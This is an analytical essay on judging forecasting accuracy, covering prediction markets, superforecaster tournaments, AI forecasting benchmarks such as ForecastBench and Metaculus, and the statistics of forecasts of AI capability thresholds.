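Thirty daily scores for one race all depend on the same outcome. Suppose a market gives a candidate a 60% chance every day and a model gives him 50%. If he wins, the market's Brier score is 0.16 each day and the model's is 0.25. If he loses, the market's is 0.36 and the model's is still 0.25. Either way, the same forecaster has the better score on all thirty days. Adding more states helps less than it seems to, because an error in the national polls affects most of them in the same direction.

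The market's advantage didn't extend to every contest. Someone who followed the forecast by FiveThirtyEight, the polling website, and bet on control of the House of Representatives at Kalshi's prices would have made 32 cents per dollar. But this is a single outcome, like the presidential race, and is no stronger as evidence of which forecaster is better.

### A million questions

The largest record, which contains no experts, is a set of about a million resolved questions that Dickerson, Shinitzky and three colleagues examined in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The questions came from the prediction markets Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold and the forecasting platform Metaculus, and covered twelve subjects and horizons from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the main finding that events given a probability of p% happened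 about p% of the time.

This measures calibration, not whether the platforms beat experts, because the researchers compared each platform's probabilities with the outcomes rather than with expert forecasts on the same questions. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects to judging markets by calibration, since a sports market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated without showing which teams were more likely to win.

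Pooling so many questions can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose political events priced at 70 cents happen 80% of the time and sporting events at the same price happen 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the combined rate is 70%, so the platform looks perfectly calibrated even though its prices are ten points off in both categories.

Real markets show signs of this. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the subject, the time left before the outcome, the combination of the two, and the size of the trades together explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration. The abstract of the million-question paper also mentions systematic over- and underestimation "in highly consequential areas". Its preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be knowable "earlier and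 more broadly than often assumed", while the published abstract claims only that the platforms' forecasts were informative.

Diercks and his colleagues tested calibration on the economic series themselves. For each release, they checked where the outcome fell within the market's probability distribution. If the distribution is calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of it. Headline inflation and unemployment fell in the low part of the distribution a little too often, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.06. The economists suggest that traders may pay extra for contracts that protect them against bad news, which would push up the price of contracts on high inflation. So a platform can be well calibrated over a million questions and still be somewhat biased on an economic series that a central bank cares about.

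An average Brier score is no substitute for a benchmark either. In August 2026, Kalshi published a study of 2.3 million bets, and Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* reported that Kalshi's scores were especially good for economic and financial markets. The article compares them with 0.25, the score of a coin flip. But economic markets usually offer several contracts on the same number, and most of them are easy to predict. For example, one inflation release might have ten contracts. Eight concern levels so far from the likely outcome that the answer is nearly certain, and the market correctly prices them at 1 or 99 cents. The other two are toss-ups, which it prices at 50 cents. The expected average score is 0.058, less than a quarter of the coin flip's, even though the market does no better than a coin flip on the only two questions worth asking.

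A forecaster can be compared with experts only on questions that both have answered. A million questions would be more than enough to detect a small edge if experts had answered them too, but for American inflation there are still only twelve shared questions a year.

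## Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments provide the shared questions that most market records lack. The organisers write the questions, decide how and when each will resolve, and score every participant on the outcomes. The best-known example is the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events, mostly geopolitical ones more than a month away (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

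In a tournament, everyone forecasts the same questions by the same deadlines, which meets two of the conditions for a fair comparison. When many people enter, the organisers can also pick out the best forecasters and test them again on new questions.

Some tournaments assign forecasters to groups at random. In ACE, volunteers could partly choose their team, and news coverage drew more of them to particular teams, so a team could do well by attracting better forecasters. In IARPA's follow-up, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the organisers randomly assigned volunteers to three research groups. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu analysed one group's records in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021).

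Even in a tournament, forecasters may answer different questions at different times. In that group's first season, active participants answered an average of only 14 of the 188 questions, and they could forecast at any time while a question was open. Accuracy improved steadily as the outcome approached, so a forecaster could look skilled just by answering late. Himmelstein and his co-authors had to adjust for both timing and question difficulty.

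### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the ACE tournament. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the intelligence community had by then set more than 200 questions, on topics from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. It also reports that the project's best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts.

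That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because a question that stays open for 100 days counts a hundred times, and the last few weeks are often easy. Someone who always bets against change might also do well. The comparison with other teams is more informative. The company that grew out of the project says the project was 35% to 72% more accurate than the other four teams. That lead is too large to be luck over hundreds of questions, though recruitment may explain part of it.

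The project's most important evidence is about individual forecasters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, after the first year the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. These teams clearly outperformed all the other groups. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that the superforecasters maintained their accuracy for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, though the researchers had expected them to fall back towards the average.

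A good second year is stronger evidence of skill than a winning first year, because luck may explain much of the first-year win. If 3,000 people forecast with equal skill, the 60 who finish in the top 2% will be average the next year. If researchers select those 60 before the new questions resolve, they don't need to correct the second-year result for the other 2,940 forecasters, because they are testing only one group.

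Before the superforecasters' second year, the researchers gave them able and active teammates who shared news and questioned each other's reasoning. Their second-year results therefore don't measure how much of their original lead was skill. If half of that lead had been luck and the new teams improved their forecasts by the same amount, the lead would not have appeared to shrink. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to leave a random half of the top 2% in their original working conditions.

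Persistent success is also evidence of skill only if the two years are different enough. A forecaster who habitually underrates the chance of change will do well in two quiet years in a row.

### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

Himmelstein and his co-authors had cleaner data, because nobody moved the best forecasters into special teams. They split each season's questions into an earlier and a later half and correlated forecasters' scores between the two.

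| | Season 1 (2018) | Season 2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average number answered per forecaster | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between halves | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

The ranges cover three ways of measuring accuracy. A correlation of 0.4 means that a group chosen for its scores in the earlier half should keep about 40% of its lead in the later half. In a normal distribution, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so forecasters chosen from that group would average about 1.0 above it on new questions. With a correlation of 0.66, they would average about 1.6 above it. Skill therefore persists, but top scorers lose between a third and two-thirds of their lead in the later half.

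The number of questions needed for a stable estimate depends on how the estimate will be used. Himmelstein and colleagues predicted accuracy on later questions from past performance, tests of intelligence and thinking style, and demographic details. By the time 20 questions had resolved, past performance was a better predictor than the tests. In the first season, the number of forecasts people had made was the most useful part of that performance until about 40 questions had resolved, and after that their accuracy was the most useful part. The extra information clearly justified a more complicated model only after about 60 questions. After 80 questions, the best model explained 57% of the lasting differences between forecasters in the first season but only 35% in the second, where it took 200 questions to reach 53%.

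Those totals count all the questions the tournament had resolved, but most forecasters had answered only some of them. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how a test's reliability grows with its length, gives a rough estimate of how many answers each forecaster needs. In the second season, each half contained about 27 answers per forecaster. Two such records would each need between 55 and 95 answers for the correlation between them to reach 0.8.

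A tournament open to the public includes many poor forecasters, and a short record is enough to distinguish them from good ones. Distinguishing the best from the very good, or from a consensus, takes hundreds of questions. For example, confirming a perfect forecaster's edge over a consensus that is ten points off takes 620 questions.

Giving more weight to people with good records improved the crowd's forecasts. Himmelstein and his co-authors used the original form of the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. On 64 new questions in the first season, weighting by past accuracy and test results reduced the crowd's score from 0.271 to as low as 0.236. On 98 new questions in the second season, the best weighting reduced it from 0.339 to 0.323. The improvement in both seasons is better evidence than the reported p-values. Those are below 0.001, but they are too low because the first-season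 analysis uses roughly 6,000 daily scores for each method from only 64 questions.

### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

Superforecasters owe much of their fame to a claim in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted communications.

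People usually support the claim with a later study by Seth Goldstein, the programme's manager at IARPA, and three colleagues. Ignatius can't have relied on the finished study. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of the company Good Judgment, point out that fewer than a fifth of its 139 questions had closed when his column appeared.

Goldstein's study compared the Intelligence Community Prediction Market with an algorithm called All Surveys Logit, rather than comparing analysts with superforecasters. In the market, government employees traded points on a classified network. It received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people over its lifetime, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. The algorithm combined the forecasts of thousands of ordinary Good Judgment participants with those of a few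 dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. From autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the algorithm's score was 34.7% better than the market's.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb, argues that much of this lead came from the method of combining forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Leech and Yagudin first described the winning side as superforecasters, then corrected their post after a reader objected and Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.

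They raise two more problems:

- Goldstein and his colleagues chose All Surveys Logit afterwards, because it was the most accurate of about twenty methods. Their reply is that several others were within 2% of it.
- The score was an average over the days a question was open, which isn't proper when an event can close the question early. Suppose a question runs for two days, and the event can happen only on the first, with a probability of 20%. If it happens, the first day's forecast is the whole score, and otherwise it is half the score. A forecaster who states p then minimises 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.4p², so she does best to say 33%. The project rewarded its survey participants by this score, while both markets used a proper one.

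The lead probably exceeds its sampling error. The two scores were about 0.23 and 0.15, apparently on the scale that runs to 2, so the difference is 0.04 on the scale used elsewhere in this comparison. A method whose probabilities are exactly right gains that much on average when its forecasts differ from the market's by about 20 percentage points. The standard error over 139 independent questions is then at most 0.20/√139 = 0.017, less than half the lead. So one good algorithm very likely beat one thinly traded market, but the result doesn't establish that amateurs beat professionals.

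Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler argue indirectly that the superforecasters were more accurate than the analysts. The algorithm All Surveys Logit was 34.7% better than the analysts' market in one year. The next year, the project ran a market for superforecasters only, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the algorithm's. If the two were equally accurate, the superforecasters would have beaten the analysts as well. But a difference that isn't significant may still be large, and the two comparisons used different questions.

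It is also unclear how far the analysts' market represented expert opinion. Intelligence analysts specialise, and some may have bet on questions outside their specialty. David Mandel notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) that the market's users were a small, self-selected group who may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues.

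Mandel was responding to a study that compared the market with ordinary intelligence reports. The reports rarely state probabilities, so the researchers had readers estimate the probabilities the writers had in mind. Leech and Yagudin cite Mandel's finding that the readers' accuracy on these estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of their own forecasts. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so a report's apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read it.

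Direct comparisons of forecasters with experts are scarce. In the best study that Leech and Yagudin found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters led by about 3%. The sample-size formula implies that confirming a lead that small would take far more questions than any of these studies asked.

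### ForecastBench

Tournament organisers now use skilled human forecasters as the benchmark for AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems only about events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers in training. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices and conflict statistics.

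ForecastBench's human benchmark dates from 2024, when the organisers asked superforecasters and members of the public a total of 200 questions, giving each person a random 20, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The superforecasters beat every language model in the original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024). They were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model.

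By July 2026, the gap in accuracy between the leading AI systems and superforecasters had become too small to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tests whether each leading system is as accurate as the superforecasters, and reports p-values of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI; 0.15 and 0.16 for two from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four systems are within about one standard error of the human score.

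Large p-values don't prove parity, and the institute itself says that the confidence intervals are wide enough to overlap substantially. To support a claim of parity, it would have to show that the confidence interval for the difference excludes any gap large enough to matter.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first AI system to do so. Not long before, the superforecasters had led the nearest system on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The institute thinks market questions test judgment better than the generated questions, where computers have a large advantage because they can look up a lot of data. On the generated questions, 17 AI submissions were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary results.

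The market questions also have a weakness, because ForecastBench gives participants the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared all 527 forecasters in the data with that price as of August 11. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, so a system that simply copied it would have outranked all 442. After correction for the number of tests, no forecaster did significantly better than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Two forecasters who both stay near a market price will have similar scores regardless of how good their own judgment is.

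Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are competing with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Superforecasters and AI systems have answered different questions, so the organisers compare them by estimating how hard each question was. The comparison therefore lacks the main advantage of a tournament, which is that all forecasters answer the same questions. The institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

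In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster says that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. That is a good reason to doubt the first system to pass it, but chance is a poor explanation for several developers' systems all closing the gap with the human score within a year.

Claims based on past events deserve more suspicion. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses by Metaculus, describes a system with a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 resolved questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The system beat the crowd only after its developers recalibrated its forecasts, which had scored 0.0999. They did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts. Even if the two sets of forecasts typically differed by only five percentage points, confirming a lead of 0.0018 would take about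 1,800 questions. Another system, described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers also tested it on 64 live markets, which they acknowledge were too few to distinguish its performance from that of the market consensus.

### Bots and professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus has compared AI systems with people on the same questions at the same time. Each quarter, it combined the best bots' forecasts and scored the result against a team of about ten professional forecasters. A negative score means the bots did worse. Accounts of the number of shared questions vary from 48 to around 100 a quarter.

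| Quarter | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |

The professionals' lead exceeds its sampling error in three of the four quarters. Weighting each quarter by its precision gives an overall score of −14.9, with an interval from about −20 to −10, so the lead over the whole year is well established. The bots seem to have fallen further behind in 2025, but differences this large between quarters could easily be due to chance.

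These comparisons ended in mid-2025, before the release of any current AI model. On a separate Metaculus leaderboard, which uses simple bots that rely on a single prompt, the best model was still about 16 points behind the professionals in May 2026. In autumn 2025, the five best custom-built bots beat simple bots by 5 to 11 points per question. If the same improvement applied to the best model, it would be about 5 to 11 points behind the professionals.

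A quarterly comparison would probably miss a true gap of 5 points, because its standard error is also about 5 points. An 80% chance of detecting that gap would require nearly eight times as many questions, or about two years of tournaments. For a gap of 11 points, less than two quarters' worth of questions would be enough.

The disagreement between Metaculus and ForecastBench is therefore smaller than it looks. ForecastBench's leading entries search for news and combine several models, and they are compared with human forecasts from 2024. The Metaculus leaderboard compares much simpler bots with professionals who are still forecasting, some of whom use AI themselves. Metaculus also includes numeric and multiple-choice questions, while ForecastBench has only yes/no questions.

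Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament. Metaculus's own bots have finished as follows.

| Cup | Place among all entrants | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In the spring, the bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of those who answered most of the questions. It had the same numerical rank in both groups, so everyone who beat it was in the second group. Much of its advantage over the other thousand entrants may simply have come from forecasting more consistently.

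Reports in September 2026 credited an AI system with winning one of these seasonal Cups. A win by a single system is much weaker evidence than the professionals' lead in the quarterly comparisons. If ten bots and 54 committed people all forecast equally well and independently, a bot would win 16% of such Cups, and the chance of at least one bot winning in three Cups would be 40%. The obvious next step is to see where the same system finishes in the next few Cups, following the Good Judgment Project's approach with its own winners.

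### Rarer and more distant events

All these results concern events that resolve within months. Questions in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition stayed open for an average of 68 days in the first season and 87 in the second. A forecaster may do well on such questions by following the news closely and updating often, habits that *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found among the best performers. These habits help much less with a question about the next decade, because most of the relevant news hasn't happened yet.

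A tournament score also barely measures how well someone judges very small probabilities. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who calls it impossible has an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse than one who gives the correct probability. She could make that mistake on 20 questions and recover the loss by being five percentage points more accurate on one ordinary question. Her rank would barely change, but someone deciding whether to prepare for a disaster needs to know whether its chance is zero or 1%.

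Organisers can ask about remote catastrophes, as they did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but they can't score the answers soon. The Good Judgment Project needed one year of outcomes to choose its superforecasters and another to test them. The same procedure would take twenty years for questions that take ten years to resolve.

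## Forecasts of AI capability thresholds

A threshold forecast predicts whether or when a measured quantity will pass a given level. In AI, the quantity is usually a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. These forecasts matter most when the level is a proxy for something more important, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. By late 2026, enough forecasting questions had resolved to compare experts with superforecasters, though they provide far less evidence than their number suggests.

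### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not a significant difference. But superforecasters and experts differed on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

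| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give a likelihood ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But they were not independent, because better language models raised all four results. With a correlation of 0.6 between questions, the four count as about 1.4 independent questions, and shrinking the logarithm of the ratio in proportion reduces the ratio to roughly 4 to 1.

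The experts' greater optimism made their forecasts on climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A forecaster who expected every technology to advance quickly would have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

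The institute also tried two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. Anyone who claims to beat the consensus on AI should therefore have to beat the trend rule too.

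An unfinished record can also favour forecasters who expected fast progress. Participants forecast the year in which an AI would win olympiad gold, and that question could resolve in 2025 only because an AI reached the standard. Anyone who expected a later date would have had to wait longer to be proved right. For example, suppose ten thresholds each have a 20% chance of being crossed within three years, one forecaster correctly says 20%, another says 40%, and two crossings occur. Scoring only those two gives a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of the forecaster who said 40%, while scoring all ten gives 2.5 to 1 in favour of the one who said 20%.

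Metaculus ran an earlier tournament with the AI Index, a project that tracks AI progress, in 2018 and 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives the community's average Brier score as 0.146 after 2,700 predictions, but the same caution applies because many of the questions had not yet resolved.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters every month. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The problem set changes over time, so later scores could be lower, but the 2026 question can't resolve below 33%.

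A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the test's only 15 problems. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would get at least five right in about 5% of tests. If ten equally good models each took an independent test, there would be a 39% chance that at least one got five or more right. The best score on a short test therefore overstates what the best model can do. But the forecasters were asked to predict the best score, so their forecast was too low whether or not luck contributed.

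In April and May 2026, the panel forecast 80% time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is how long human experts take to do software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the longest horizon at the start of the survey as 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

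The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 matches a doubling time of seven months, METR's older estimate of the long-run trend. A four-month doubling time, closer to recent estimates, would give about 6.4 hours. The same panel's median expert expected an eight-hour horizon only by 2030. If the horizon grew from 3.4 hours to only eight by the end of 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen to more than three years. Different people may have given the two median answers, but both can be right only if progress slows abruptly.

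METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures usually refer to tasks that models complete half the time. If this one does too, the 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, is shorter. METR had put the Mythos preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, at least five times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a 40-hour week implies an 80% horizon of up to about eight hours, the level the median expert expected by 2030.

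Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
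| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These errors go in both directions, so forecasters don't always underestimate AI. The respondents' 80% intervals look well calibrated, since they contained the benchmark results an average of 81% of the time. But this average comes from about 140 people forecasting the same five numbers. One surprising result would have made many intervals miss at once, as happened with revenue, where only 58% contained the result.

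Forecasts also depended on when respondents answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Comparing early and late respondents would therefore mostly measure who had seen the news.

### How fast AI 2027 expected progress to be

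The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, describes a trade-off between making a scenario specific and making it likely to be right. The scenario's overall timeline was close to the median forecast that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, held when writing began. A scenario like this describes a single detailed path without probabilities, so it can't be scored with proper scoring rules.

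In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as its AI 2027 scenario had predicted. Its averages over categories range from 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. That is reasonable, but someone free to choose the weights after seeing the results could report anything from 58% to 84%.

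The individual grades also depend on choices about what the scenario had predicted. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the graph they originally published, which contained an error. AI's effect on the speed of software research received a low grade. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how large the effect was in early 2025.

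Finding that AI progressed at 65% of the pace in AI 2027 doesn't show whether the scenario beat the consensus, because the grading includes no consensus forecast. Suppose experts had expected a third of the scenario's pace. The scenario would have missed by 0.35 and the experts by 0.32, so the experts would have been slightly closer. Proportionally, though, the scenario would have been closer, since it was too fast by a factor of 1.5 and the experts would have been too slow by a factor of 2.0. Many AI measures grow exponentially, so the choice between these scales could determine which forecast is judged more accurate.

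By November 2026, two commentators had reached opposite conclusions about the AI 2027 scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports that METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). He considers this several months ahead of AI 2027, in which AI speeds up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

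In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter research tasks than AI 2027 predicted. He also finds that the gap grew between June and October. Naam and AI 2027 may both be right, because the overall rate of progress and the length of real tasks are different quantities. The AI 2027 team's own models also give very different task lengths for the scenario. By the end of 2026, the 80% horizon is about three working weeks in one model and about a year in a newer one.

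### Twenty benchmarks with one cause

Developers raise most benchmark scores by the same means, chiefly more computing power and better training, so the scores tend to rise together. If the results on 20 benchmarks have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, they count as about 20/(1 + 19 × 0.6) = 1.6 independent questions. Adding more equally correlated benchmarks would not raise this above 1.7.

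As with the mpox questions, the extra benchmarks add very little evidence about a challenger who is always on the same side of the consensus. Suppose a challenger knows only the consensus and always predicts a slightly higher number, and each of the 20 scores has an even chance of exceeding the consensus. If the results were independent, this challenger would win at least 15 of them, which is significant under a sign test, in 2% of years. If the results are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the challenger wins at least 15 in about 32% of years. It wins all 20 in about 8% of years, compared with one in a million if the results were independent.

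At 20 such questions a year, it would take 96 years to collect the equivalent of the 155 independent questions needed to confirm a 20-point gap, even if each year were independent of the last.

### A threshold is crossed only once

An inflation forecaster gets a new outcome every month, but an AI system can pass a given threshold for the first time only once. Suppose one forecaster's median time to the crossing is two years and another's is 20. The simplest model gives each forecast a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of a crossing in the next month stays the same until one occurs. The hazard is ln 2 divided by the median, or 0.347 per year for the first forecaster and 0.0347 for the second.

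If the crossing comes after t years, the likelihood ratio in favour of the faster forecaster is

0.347e^(−0.347t) / 0.0347e^(−0.0347t) = 10e^(−0.312t).

If it has not come after t years, the ratio in favour of the slower forecaster is e^(0.312t).

| Years | If the crossing comes then | If it has not come by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 to 1 for the faster | 1.4 to 1 for the slower |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 for the faster | 1.9 to 1 for the slower |
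| 5 | 2.1 to 1 for the faster | 4.8 to 1 for the slower |
| 7.4 | Even | 10 to 1 for the slower |
| 9.6 | 2 to 1 for the slower | 20 to 1 for the slower |

A crossing at year two, the faster forecaster's median, is only moderate evidence for that forecaster, even though the two medians differ by a factor of ten. No single crossing can favour the faster forecaster by more than 10 to 1, the ratio of the hazards. Two crossings at year two would favour the faster forecaster by 29 to 1 if they were independent, but AI thresholds passed in the same year are seldom independent. The evidence can favour the slower forecaster by 20 to 1, but only after almost ten years without a crossing.

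Real disagreements are often much smaller. The median superforecaster on the institute's panel expected an eight-hour time horizon by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. If METR measured an eight-hour horizon at the end of 2026, the result would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.6 to 1 under the same model, although both forecasts would have been years too late.

A constant hazard suits a sudden breakthrough better than a steadily rising score, because each new measurement of the score shows how close it is to the threshold before it crosses. A record that contains only crossing dates leaves out this evidence.

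### When the measurement decides the outcome

Resolving a threshold question also requires measuring the quantity, and the result can depend more on the method than on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently an AI system learns to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that Astra got that score with a harness (the software connecting a model to a test) that rival developers can't use. It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness.

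Suppose a question had asked whether any model would exceed 85% in 2026, and a challenger had put the probability at 80% while the consensus put it at 20%. If a model passed 85% with one harness but none did with the other, the likelihood ratio would be 4 to 1 for the challenger under the first harness and 4 to 1 against under the second. Both scores are valid, but they measure performance under different conditions, so the organisers would have had to name the harness in advance.

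Organisers also revise the tests. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the second version of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 to correct errors in 42% of problems across the whole benchmark. Anyone who forecast this score in 2025 was forecasting performance on the original version. If a fifth of the original answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score 80% and could not reach a 90% threshold.

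Epoch AI found similar problems in the 2025 survey. OSWorld's organisers changed most of its tasks in July, halfway through the forecast period, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. For FrontierMath, the survey gave respondents a starting score of about 25% from OpenAI's internal tests, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's own tests, where o3's best score was closer to 18.7%. A respondent who correctly predicted a gain of 20 points could therefore still have given the wrong final score.

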